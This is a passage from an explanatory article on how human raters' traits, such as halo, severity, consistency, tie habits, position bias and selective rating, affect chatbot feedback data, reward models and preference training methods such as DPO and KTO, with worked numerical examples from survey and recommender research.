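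The model still flagged three possible halo raters in the second dataset, with probabilities of .95, .99 and 1.00. Two others had probabilities of .64 and .59. The highest probability in the first dataset was .74, which Eckes and Jin considered inconclusive because its standard error was .44. But that standard error adds no information, because for a yes-or-no quantity it follows from the probability itself, as √(.74 × .26) = .44. Under the model, this rater had about a one-in-four chance of being normal.

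These data were a hard case for the method. In the first dataset, two of the three criteria had nearly the same difficulty, at 0.37 and 0.40 logits under the plain model. In the second, the nine difficulties ranged only from −0.66 to 0.62. The raters also scored few essays compared with the test's normal workload of at least 63. The three flagged raters may therefore show real halo that the overall fit indices missed, or they may be false alarms. Eckes and Jin recommend looking more closely at these raters' scores.

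Correcting for halo hardly changed the examinees' results. Examinees moved an average of 1.29 places in the first ranking and 0.83 in the second, while an earlier correction for centrality had moved them by about 4 and 3.5 places. Similarly, in Jin and Chiu's simulation, ignoring halo biased the estimates of severity and criterion difficulty, but not the estimates of the people being assessed. This is reassuring for an exam board that needs one overall result for each examinee, but less so for a developer who wants to know whether a user found an answer accurate, because halo affects ratings of individual qualities such as accuracy.

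### Is halo a lasting trait?

The mixture model assigns each rater to one class for all their ratings, which assumes that halo is stable. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?*, found that halo was mostly unstable. In their laboratory study, its stability averaged only .20 when the behavior being rated changed, and .18 when both the people and their behavior changed. Halo was moderately stable when raters saw the same people in the same recordings. Stability was also very low in a field study of teacher ratings, in which the teacher, the teacher's role or the semester varied.

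Some of this instability may come from the poor measures of halo, since a noisy measure gives inconsistent results. But noise alone would not explain why halo was steadier when the material stayed the same. Murphy and Anhalt concluded that halo depends partly on the particular rating situation. If that holds for chat, a user's halo on recipes would poorly predict their halo on politics, and halo would not count as a rater trait in the sense used here.

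### An audit of language-model graders

Language models that grade essays can also show halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited 12 of them with a measure based on residuals, the differences between actual scores and those a Rasch model predicts. If a grader gives an essay unexpectedly high scores on several criteria, the residuals correlate.

The average correlation was .264 for the models' grades of Portuguese essays and .148 for trained people's grades of English essays. This gap just exceeded the .10 margin that Sunkavalli had set in advance as the sign of greater halo in the models. But the essays and criteria differed, so Sunkavalli also had the models grade two of the English essay sets. There, the models' values were lower than the human raters', with a median of .19 against .36 and .47 for the two people on one set, and .37 against .53 and .59 on the other.

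The human raters' halo index values ranged from .00 to .26 when Sunkavalli fitted the measurement model to human scores alone, and rose to between .36 and .59 when he included the language models, even though the human scores were the same in both analyses. An index that depends this much on which other raters are included is a poor basis for comparing raters across studies. Sunkavalli leaves open whether models or people show more halo.

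A separate experiment gives clearer evidence. When six of the cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate call rather than all at once, the median correlation fell from .31 to .16, with drops in five of the six models. The essays and models were the same, so real overlap between the qualities can't explain the drop. The remaining correlation could still be true or illusory halo. It is unclear how well separate scoring would work for people, who remember their earlier scores, while a new call to a model can start without them.

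### Halo in PRISM's attribute ratings

PRISM meets some of the mixture model's conditions. Participants could rate seven qualities, and Chen and colleagues report average scores from 63.7 for creativity to 85.1 for safety. However, fluency, factuality, helpfulness and safety all average between 79 and 85, so a user who fails to distinguish among those four would be hard to detect. Participants could also mark a quality as not applicable. In conversations on a free topic, they did so about a fifth of the time for values and for diversity of viewpoints.

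The data are mainly short of rated answers. A typical participant rated the qualities of only about six, while raters in Eckes and Jin's second dataset scored roughly 30 essays each, which Eckes and Jin already considered few. No one else rated the same answers, either. If Ana gives a reply 90 for both fluency and accuracy, there is no second rating to check whether the reply deserved both scores. Knowing how difficult each criterion usually is does not help much, because accuracy may be easy to achieve in a reply about boiling eggs and hard in one about medieval taxation.

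Another problem is that only winning answers received these ratings. An answer can win by being very fluent or by being very accurate, so the two qualities may overlap less among winners than among all answers. Other features of the design make the scores more alike. Kirk and colleagues found that the scores bunched toward 100, which leaves little room for differences. Participants had also formed an overall opinion during the preceding conversation, before they rated any single quality. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the observed correlations give neither an upper nor a lower limit on real overlap.

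The ratings still contain some information about specific qualities, not just an overall impression, at least when averaged over many people. Chen and colleagues found that participants who gave a quality higher priority in the survey tended to favor models that other participants had rated highly on that quality. The association averaged 0.93 rating points when the researchers paired each priority with the matching quality, and −0.06 when they paired it with a different one. But when they averaged participants' ratings for each of the 21 chat models, the seven qualities correlated at .92 on average across models. Better models may really be better at everything, or all participants may respond to the same surface features (longer answers, for example, seemed more factual to them). The ratings also can't show which individual users are prone to illusory halo.

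A developer could learn more by borrowing Lai and colleagues' design. The developer would randomly assign users to rate either accuracy alone or all seven qualities, and would include answers that users had rejected. Independent fact-checks would show whether users rate false but pleasant answers as accurate.

### What a thumbs-up can show

Halo can't be detected in a single thumbs-up, because there are no separate scores to compare. The newer digital version of the German test has a similar limitation because it uses one holistic scoring guide, which Eckes and Jin describe as minimizing halo by design. An irrelevant impression can still influence a single overall score, even though there are no separate scores in which to see its effect.

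Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to the warm reply with the wrong date. The user may have believed the date because the reply was friendly, or may have noticed the mistake and liked the reply anyway. Both explanations would still be possible even if fact-checks showed that this user regularly approves of warm, inaccurate replies. The developer would have to ask the user about accuracy separately to tell them apart.

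## Which rater traits survive in pairwise choices?

A thumbs-up depends on the user's severity as well as on the answer. Severity doesn't affect a forced choice between two answers, because harsh and lenient users alike have to pick one. Some other traits do affect these choices, and severity matters again when users can reject both answers.

### Why the offset cancels

Suppose users privately score each answer by Raj's formula (slope × reward + offset, plus noise) before they choose. Ana and Ben again have the same slope of 10, and Ana's offset is 30 points higher. If two replies have rewards of 2 and 1, she scores them 85 and 75 on average, and he scores them 55 and 45. Both put the first reply 10 points ahead. The offset appears in both of a user's scores, so it drops out of the difference:

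score(A) − score(B) = user slope × (r(A) − r(B)) + difference in noise

Anything else that shifts both scores equally also cancels out. Ben may be harsher about legal questions than about recipes, or harsher in March than in January, but neither affects which of two answers he picks. A dislike of long answers still affects his choice when only one of the two is long, but it is a preference rather than severity.

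The slope does not cancel. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the curve in the Bradley–Terry model. If the noise has the form that this model assumes, then

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(user slope × (r(A) − r(B)))

The slope here is relative to the size of the user's noise. When A leads by one point, a user with a slope of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, compared with 73% for a slope of 1 and 88% for a slope of 2. A positive slope affects how certain the choice is but not which answer is more likely to win, so Raj's per-user correction leaves pair accuracy unchanged.

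Centrality can also disappear in pairwise choices. If Carla compresses her impressions into the middle of the scale, her slope and noise shrink together, and she may choose between two answers as reliably as anyone. A rater with low discrimination has a small slope relative to the noise and chooses almost at random. Forced choices can therefore distinguish these two raters, although their average ratings look alike. This only works if the raters compare the answers themselves. If a researcher builds pairs from Carla's ratings instead, many pairs will have no winner because both answers got the same middle score.

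### Consistency or strength of preference?

Now let users want different things. Suppose a user's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its detail and its warmth, and compare two users:

| User | Slope | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Slope × weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Ella | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 and 1 |

David cares twice as much as Ella about both qualities, but Ella chooses more consistently. If answer A has one more unit of detail and answer B has one more unit of warmth, A leads by 1 point for David and 0.5 points for Ella. Multiplying by their slopes, 1 for David and 2 for Ella, makes both leads 1, so each picks A 73% of the time. Their choice probabilities also match on every other pair. Repeating a pair would not distinguish them, since each would pick A about 73 times in a hundred.

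Choices show that both users weigh detail twice as heavily as warmth, and no positive slope could reverse that order. A developer who only wants to choose answers for David can therefore ignore the problem. It matters when the developer compares users, for example to find a compromise that gives more say to people with stronger preferences. It also matters when a user's choices look nearly random, because the user may be indifferent or clicking carelessly.

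Researchers who study choices between products or travel routes have argued about this for years. They call the slope "scale" and usually set it to 1. Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this convention reflects the fact that the data identify only the product of scale and taste.

Some researchers have tried to estimate how both taste and scale vary across a population. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig et al., 2010) introduced a model for this, after others had argued that much apparent variation in taste is really variation in scale. Hess and Rose tested the general approach on 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, who chose between routes that differed in time and cost. When the model assumed normal distributions for the weights on time and cost, adding a random scale improved the log-likelihood,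 a measure of fit, by 307 points. Earlier studies would have taken this as evidence that people differ in scale.

However, multiplying a normal variable by a random scale also changes the shape of its distribution, and the new shape alone may improve the fit. Hess and Rose therefore repeated the test with lognormal distributions, which keep their shape when multiplied by a lognormal scale. The improvement fell to 3 points, which they attributed to simulation error. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, likewise concluded that no model in a wider family can separate differences in scale from other reasons why tastes are correlated. If users who respond strongly to accuracy also respond strongly to tone, they may be unusually consistent, or people who care about one may tend to care about the other.

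Models for crowdsourced comparisons seem to be an exception to this result. CrowdBT, one of the methods compared in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), estimates each annotator's reliability and gives unreliable annotators less influence. It can do this because it assumes that everyone shares one set of item scores. That assumption fails for personal tastes, so even a perfectly consistent user with unusual tastes will look unreliable.

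Hess and Rose suggest tying scale to observed facts about the person or the situation, or measuring it separately. For chat, a user's reading time might serve as such a measure, although people also read slowly when a choice is close.

### When consistency varies between questions

A positive slope preserves the order of answers only if it is the same for all the comparisons. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies what happens when people attend closely to some pairs and barely look at others. In this model, the log-odds of a choice are

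log-odds = default + attention × (r(A) − r(B))

The default is a tendency to pick one option regardless of the reward, and attention plays the part of the slope.

Suppose response A is better than B, and B is better than C. People pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time because the flaw in C is easy to see next to B. The majority picks the better response in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these pairs ranks B above A because B's large win over C raises its score. The same could happen with one user who checks code carefully but skims everything else.

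Xing also proves that choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. Some defaults fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. If a user habitually picks whichever answer has a familiar format, without weighing the content, the model records a preference for that format. Real votes from Chatbot Arena contain more circular patterns, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, than sampling noise would produce. Uneven attention could cause them, but so could pooling voters who want different things.

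### Thumbs bring severity back

A thumbs-up compares an answer with the user's own standard rather than with another answer. We can write its probability as σ(user slope × reward − user threshold). If Ana and Ben both have a slope of 1, but Ana's threshold is 0 and Ben's is 2, then Ana gives an answer with a reward of 1 a thumbs-up 73% of the time, and Ben does so 27% of the time. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) says that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people, while a comparison has a clear meaning but is only useful if the two items are well matched.

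*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) analyzes the effect of unknown thresholds in a simple case. All users agree on the order of the items, there is no noise, and each user approves every item above a personal threshold. Two items can then be ordered only if some user's threshold lies between them. For a near-perfect ranking of n items, the number of users has to grow in proportion to n², while the number of comparisons needed grows only as n log n. If Ben's thumbs followed this rule, they would never show which of two approved answers he liked better.

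Thresholds also seem to depend on the task. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes training chatbots already in public use, reports that the ratio of positive to negative thumbs differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. As a result, reward models learned to detect the type of use instead of quality. Users also tended to skip the thumbs after a clarifying question and press them at the end of a conversation, so a missing thumb is not a neutral rating.

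### Training on thumbs and training on pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chat model on pairs without a separate reward model. It uses an implicit reward, r, based on how much more probable the model makes an answer than it was before this training. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

where β is a constant. Only the difference between the two answers matters, so a user's severity has no effect.

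Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced, needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. *SLIME* (2026) gives its loss in this form:

desirable answer: λ_D × (1 − σ(β × (r − z₀)))

undesirable answer: λ_U × σ(β × (r − z₀))

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels count. The reference point z₀ depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, not on who gave the label. If Ana and Ben like a reply equally but only Ana's standard is low enough for a thumbs-up, her label makes the reply more probable and Ben's thumbs-down makes it less probable. If they had each compared the reply with a worse one instead, both choices would have pushed the model the same way.

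Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable answer. A harsh annotator and a lenient one would supply the same mix of labels this way, so the result doesn't show how KTO performs when annotators have different thresholds. KTO also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples, which suggests that it could still learn from a user who rarely approves. A developer could set KTO's label weights separately for each user, but the weights only change how much a label counts, so a good reply that Ben marked down would still count as undesirable.

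### Ties and position

Many comparison tools let users declare a tie, and some people do so much more readily than others. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, adds a tie threshold α to the Bradley–Terry model. With d = r(A) − r(B),

P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

α was originally interpreted as the smallest difference a judge can perceive. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets it to about 1.10 for everyone, so that equally good answers tie half the time. A more decisive user with an α of 0.2 would call such answers a tie only 10% of the time.

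Ignoring this trait distorts the slope. The user's preferences look stronger than they are if the developer discards ties, and weaker if the developer counts each tie as half a win for each answer. Suppose A leads by one point and α is 1.10. The user picks A 47.5% of the time, picks B 10.9% of the time, and declares a tie otherwise. Discarding ties leaves A with 81% of the remaining choices, which implies a lead of 1.47 points. Counting them as half-wins gives A a 68% share, which implies a lead of 0.77 points. Discarding ties does not distort the slope under Davidson's rival model, in which the ratio of A's wins to B's wins does not depend on how often the user ties.

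Discarding ties is common practice. Chen, Yang and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 left out pairs of similar answers when they applied DPO. In Chen and Yang's experiments, adding ties to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse, while DPO variants built on the two tie models avoided this loss. But these ties came from automatic scores, so the results don't show how people differ in declaring ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of human preference data with ties as a limitation.

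*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, found that annotators differed widely in how often they declared ties, from 0% to 25.7% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. Ratings varied more between annotators than ties did, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranging from 10% to 81%.

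Annotators picked image A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. Part of this range may come from position bias, a tendency to favor the first or second option, though differences in tie rates would also affect it. Position bias adds a constant to the log-odds that, unlike severity, does not cancel. A user with a lean of 0.5 toward the left picks the left answer 62% of the time when the two are equally good. If the right answer is better by 0.3 points, the user picks the right answer 45% of the time. Randomly swapping the sides keeps this bias from favoring any particular answer and lets an analyst estimate the lean.

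### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Asking raters how much better one answer is makes their feedback depend again on how they use the scale. Suppose two users both think answer A is 2 points better than answer B. If one says "much better" for any lead above 1 point and the other only for leads above 3, only the first will call A "much better".

These grades could help with the problem of David and Ella. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats each grade as a known number of reward points and shows when this determines the scale. Say "slightly better" is worth 1 point and "much better" is worth 2. If A is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than C, and A is much better than C, the grades add up as score differences would, and the scale remains unknown. If A is only slightly better than C, the grades don't add up, and the mismatch can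 be used to determine the scale. The paper applies this to differences in scale between prompts. It would work between users only if "much better" were worth the same number of points to everyone, which is doubtful.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use absolute labels instead. Their model gives each answer an average reward and a spread, and multiplying both by the same number leaves pairwise choices unchanged. To fix the scale, they add two labels per answer, which record whether it passes a low threshold and whether it passes a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 2, and an answer passes them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, its average and spread must both be 2. The thresholds must be the same for every label. Fang and colleagues met this requirement by applying common cutoffs to scores from reward models and AI judges. If the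 labels were users' thumbs, each user would apply a different threshold, so the labels meant to fix the scale would also reflect each user's severity.

### Personal tastes in Arena votes

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much a platform could gain by knowing its users' tastes. They used 128,317 English-language votes from Arena, the current name of Chatbot Arena. Voters chose answer A 34% of the time, B 35%, a tie 17%, and "both bad" 15%. In the model, an answer's value V depends on its accuracy as judged by an AI model, 13 features such as length and tables, and which chat model wrote it. Users differ in how much they value these things. The chance of choosing A is

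P(A) = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_0) + e^(V_A) + e^(V_B))

where V_0 is the value of rejecting both. Suppose V_A is 1 and V_B is 0. Raising V_0 from 0 to 2 increases rejections from 21% to 67%, but A still gets 73% of the remaining votes. Severity would therefore show up in V_0.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 users and had a router choose among ten models' answers to each of 4,916 prompts. A router given only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54% against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. A router also given the user's tastes had a predicted win rate of 65%. Nobody voted on the routed answers, so both figures depend on the estimated tastes.

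Those estimates assume that the noise is the same size for every user, so differences in consistency can appear only as differences in taste. The model also treats a user's tastes for different features as unrelated, while a careless voter would respond weakly to all of them. Hess and Rose warn that models that treat tastes as unrelated are likely to overstate how much tastes differ between people when consistency varies. If that happened here, the 65% is probably too high. Some of the 16% of users who appear to give accuracy no weight may also just be inattentive. Counting ties as half a win for each answer, as Fradkin and colleagues do, would also make indecisive voters look as if they had weak tastes.

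Severity is missing from the model as well, because the threshold V_0 varies with the prompt but not with the user. Suppose Ben rejects two long answers with tables because he rejects most answers. In the model, these rejections can come from chance, the prompt, or a dislike of length and tables, but not from Ben's high standards. Attributing them to dislike would exaggerate how much tastes vary and how valuable personalization is. The size of this error is unknown. It could affect the win rates only through the estimated tastes, since the threshold cancels when the model compares two answers directly.

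The risk is greater when a platform learns one user's tastes from a short history. In another simulation, users could also reject both answers, and the router reached a 60% win rate after 40 rounds of feedback. The simulated users had no personal thresholds, so their rejections were better evidence of taste than Ben's would be. A platform could add a user threshold to V_0, but estimating it would require repeated votes from each person. Arena links only some votes to the same voter, mostly within one sitting, and Fradkin and colleagues did not use those links.

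## Can severity be identified when users rate only their own chats?

Estimating a person's severity requires repeated ratings from that person and a link to other raters. Private chats normally lack that link. Even the same prompt entered twice is likely to produce two different replies, as Cooper and Zafiroglu note in *Constraining Participation* (2024).

### A harsh user and a badly served user

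Leave slopes and noise aside for now, and suppose that

rating = quality + user offset

with quality measured in rating points. Over several months, Ben's ratings of his own chats average 55 and Ana's average 75. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Ben's average quality | Ben's offset | Ana's average quality | Ana's offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is harsher | 75 | −20 | 75 | 0 |
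| Ben gets worse replies | 55 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Some of each | 65 | −10 | 75 | 0 |

In each row, Ben's offset makes up for the difference in quality, so the explanations imply the same value for every rating. More ratings of his own chats would not show which explanation is right.

A developer can learn which replies Ben likes best without knowing his severity, because the offset cancels when his ratings are compared with each other. But the developer needs to know it to find out whether the chatbot serves Ben worse than Ana.

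Subtracting each user's average from that user's ratings assumes that all users get equally good replies on average, which amounts to choosing the first row of the table for everyone. If Ben writes in a language that the chatbot handles badly, the subtraction removes the evidence that he gets worse replies.

### What shared answers add

Suppose Ana and Ben now rate the same four answers, and Ben's ratings average 60 while Ana's average 70. Because the answers are the same, the 10-point gap estimates the difference in severity. That accounts for 10 of the 20 points between the averages from their own chats and leaves 10 for other causes. Ben may have received worse replies, asked harder questions, or wanted things that this chatbot rarely provides.

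This calculation assumes that each user rates shared and private material equally harshly, which may be false. A test answer responds to somebody else's question, so Ben may rate it generously because nothing depends on it, or he may miss an error that he would have caught in his own field. If he is 20 points harsher than Ana in private but only 10 points harsher on the test, then their private replies were equally good, but the calculation wrongly suggests that Ben's were worse.

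Ben's taste can also bias the estimate if all four answers share a feature he dislikes. Varied answers would reduce this problem, as would simple factual answers that leave little room for taste.

Four answers are also too few to estimate the gap precisely. If each rating scatters around its expected value with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points. Reducing that to 5 would take 32 shared answers.

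### Why film ratings are easier

Recommender systems estimate something like severity routinely. A standard baseline model predicts a rating from three numbers:

expected rating = overall average + user bias + film bias

If films average 3.6 stars, a popular film scores 0.6 above average, and a critical viewer rates 0.4 below average, the model predicts 3.8 stars. The user bias can be identified because many people rate the same film. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) describes a dataset in which 480,000 users gave about 100 million ratings to 18,000 films. That is roughly 5,500 ratings per film, compared with at most one for a private chat reply. About 99% of the possible user–film pairs have no rating, but people who have no film in common can still be linked indirectly through other users' ratings.

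Even for films, the user bias reflects both severity and how well people choose what to watch. People choose films they expect to enjoy, so a person who chooses well will have a higher bias than an equally lenient person who watches whatever is on.

### Possible links between chat users

**Shared test answers** are the most direct way to link different users' ratings. Their main drawback is the time users spend rating them. A service could spread 32 of them over several months, at one or two a week. Some users would refuse, and those who accept may rate differently from those who don't.

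**Anchoring vignettes** come from survey research, where the same problem arises because people rate their own lives. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, although Mexican voters had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election.

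The respondents also rated how much say five invented people had, all of whom lacked clean drinking water. These vignettes ranged from Alison, whose neighbors supported an opposition candidate who was about to win, to Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than Moses. When King and colleagues placed each respondent's self-rating relative to the same respondent's vignette ratings, the order of the two countries reversed.

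Two vignettes are enough to remove both an offset and a slope in a simple version without noise. Set the level of the worse vignette to 0 and that of the better one to 1. Then

own level = (own rating − rating of worse vignette) / (rating of better vignette − rating of worse vignette)

For a chatbot, the worse vignette might describe a man called Tom who asks when the last train leaves, gets the wrong time and misses the train. In the better one, Tom gets the right time in one sentence. Users would rate how well the chatbot served Tom in each. Suppose Ben rates the vignettes 23 and 63 and the reply in his own chat 55, while Ana rates them 35 and 85 and the reply in hers 75. Their ratings of their own replies differ by 20 points, but both replies are 0.8 of the way from the worse vignette to the better one, since (55 − 23) / (63 − 23) = 0.8 and (75 − 35) / (85 − 35) = 0.8.

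The method assumes response consistency, meaning that each person uses the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. It also assumes vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level, apart from random error. Equivalence fails if some users think a missed train is a disaster and others think it is a minor nuisance.

Evidence from health surveys counts against both assumptions. In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011) tested them on older people in England who had rated their own mobility and cognition. For response consistency, they compared the standards people applied to the vignettes with the standards implied by measurements such as walking speed and memory tests. They rejected both assumptions, although a less demanding test did not reject response consistency for cognition.

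*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* (Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues, 2013) covered eight sites in Africa and Asia. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, and the failures varied with age, sex and education. Equivalence held within some countries, which suggests that vignettes may work better for users with similar backgrounds than for a chatbot's users worldwide.

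Bago d'Uva and colleagues also describe a strategic reason for inconsistency. People who are out of work may have a motive to understate their own health, but not an invented person's. Chatbot users who expect the system to adapt have a similar motive to mark down the replies they get, but not the replies Tom gets.

Vignettes also lengthen surveys and burden respondents, as Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, where they tried replacing the text with pictures. King and colleagues' statistical model reduces this burden by giving vignettes to only some respondents and predicting everyone's thresholds from characteristics such as age or country. This is useful for comparing groups, but it would give Ben the typical thresholds of people like him rather than his own. In PRISM, Raj found that of six background characteristics,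 only gender was reliably related to users' offsets, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

**Randomly assigning models** requires no extra work from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to one of three models, each of which received at least a million prompts. The model trained most strongly to attract heart-shaped "Love" reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline. Random assignment balances harsh and lenient users across large groups, so differences in leniency are unlikely to explain the increase. The result is good evidence of the models' effect on reactions, but it does not show whether one user is harsher than another.

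A service could compare individual users by rotating all of them through the same models. Ben's low average could then not be due to his getting a worse model. But the service could attribute that average to severity only if each model did equally well on his questions and on Ana's. The drawback of rotation is that everyone would sometimes get a weaker model.

**A common reward model**, which Raj's method uses to link users, is the easiest option. The analyst treats the reward score as the measure of quality and attributes the rest of each rating to the user. Bago d'Uva and colleagues state that, in their field, this kind of correction requires health measurements that capture every systematic difference in true health between the groups being compared. Likewise, the reward model has to capture every systematic difference in quality between the replies that different users receive. If it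 overrates replies about tax law, people who ask about tax will look harsher than they are.

The usual way of training reward models makes this condition hard to meet. Bradley–Terry training compares answers to the same prompt, and adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of those comparisons. The training data therefore don't show whether Ben's replies were better than Ana's if they asked different questions. Raj added a penalty that centers the scores, but the choice of center is a convention. Independent checks, such as running the code a chatbot wrote, would be a sounder basis for comparing replies to different prompts where such checks exist, although they cover only part of what makes a reply good.

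### Users ask about different things

Ana and Ben could be equally severe, with the whole gap between their averages coming from the topics they chat about. Suppose both rate replies about coding 50 on average and replies about cooking 80. Ben rated 10 replies about coding and 2 about cooking, so his average is (10 × 50 + 2 × 80) / 12 = 55. Ana rated 2 about coding and 10 about cooking, so her average is 75.

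Comparing users within topics removes this gap, but tasks within a broad topic can still differ greatly in difficulty. Ben may be repairing an old payroll system while Ana is writing her first loop, so equal ratings for their coding replies would not show that they are equally severe. Finer topics make the comparison fairer but leave fewer ratings in each. Prompt writing also matters, since users who explain a problem clearly tend to get better replies.

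### Users choose when to rate

In practice, users rate very little, although the examples so far have assumed that they rate everything. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used Google's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in 2% of conversations. That is about one rating for every two developers, so at this rate an average user would need more than three years to leave ten.

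Feedback rates differ between services. Han and colleagues report Love reactions on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of users in a public chatbot deployment from 2022 gave at least one thumbs rating, and that about 5% of the bot's messages received one.

Some people also rate much more than others. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely to have given a thumbs up or down. Over half of those who had done so said they did it at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The survey deliberately recruited people who had left feedback, so it can't show how common these habits are among ChatGPT users in general. Among the 78 respondents who had not used the feedback buttons, the most common reason was that they didn't know about them.

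The replies that users choose to rate are probably unusual too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude, warns that very helpful and very problematic exchanges may be over-represented. A user who rates only such replies will seem to favor the ends of the scale, even if they would have rated the rest in the middle. At Meta, Love reactions clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly.

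Feedback in users' own words is more common and mostly negative. *WildFeedback* (2024) found expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations. Dissatisfaction appeared in about two and a half times as many conversations as satisfaction. In Nam and colleagues' data, about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. They suggest that users often have to correct a bad reply to get a better one, but gain nothing by praising a good one. If so, silence after a reply is often a sign that it was good enough.

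### What selective ratings do to a severity estimate

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, show why this makes the quality of a chatbot unidentifiable from thumbs alone. Their argument also applies to a single user. Let q be the share of replies that satisfy the user, and let the user rate good and bad replies at different rates. Then

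share of replies with a thumbs-up = q × rating rate for good replies

share of replies with a thumbs-down = (1 − q) × rating rate for bad replies

The analyst observes the two shares on the left and has to find three unknowns. Suppose Ben receives 1,000 replies and leaves 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. All of these explanations fit exactly:

| Replies that satisfied Ben | Rating rate for good replies | Rating rate for bad replies |
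|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.25% | 10% |
| 500 | 2% | 4% |
| 333 | 3% | 3% |

Suppose the first row is true, and that Ana is also satisfied with 800 of her 1,000 replies but rates 3% of them whether or not she is satisfied. She leaves 24 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down. Her approval rate is 80% and Ben's is 33%, so he looks much harsher, although he may have the same standard for a good reply. His habit of staying silent when satisfied may be a lasting rater trait, but it is not severity and needs a different correction. The developer should treat many of Ben's unrated replies as successes and count his thumbs-down without adjustment.

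Morandi and Viswanathan used a simulation to estimate how large the error could be. They took replies that GPT-4 had already scored, 62.5% of which counted as good, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad reply as a good one. Averaging the simulated thumbs ratings gave a quality estimate of 26%. Weighting the topics correctly raised the estimate only to 36–38%, because the simulated users also rated selectively within topics.

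Adding outside knowledge about how often people rate good and bad replies brought the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. However, the simulation favored this method because the method started by assuming that users rate about 7% of good replies, which was also the average rate in the simulation.

For a real service, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest deriving the rates from overall counts by assuming that about half of all replies are good. If 5% of replies get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, then users rate 10% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. But because these rates are derived from the assumption that half of the replies are good, they pull the estimate back toward one half. Morandi and Viswanathan consider the assumption harmless because their model treats the rates as only roughly known. Their argument is more plausible for a whole service than for one user, whose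 few ratings could hardly outweigh the starting assumption.

A service could instead ask users to rate randomly chosen replies. This would help a lot if most people complied, but some would probably rate only the replies that pleased or annoyed them. PRISM avoided this problem by having paid participants rate every opening answer.

Requested ratings may not match voluntary ones, though. Ben might give a shared test answer 60 because the form requires a number, but leave an equally good reply in his own chat unrated. The test would then show how he uses the slider, but not how bad a reply has to be before he presses thumbs-down.

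## How stable are users' rating habits and preferences?

A developer might use shared answers to estimate how severely Ben rated in March, but that estimate helps interpret his June ratings only if his severity lasts. Preferences raise the same problem. A chatbot that inferred in March that Ben likes short answers will serve him badly later if he was just in a hurry that week.

### A lasting part, an occasion part and error

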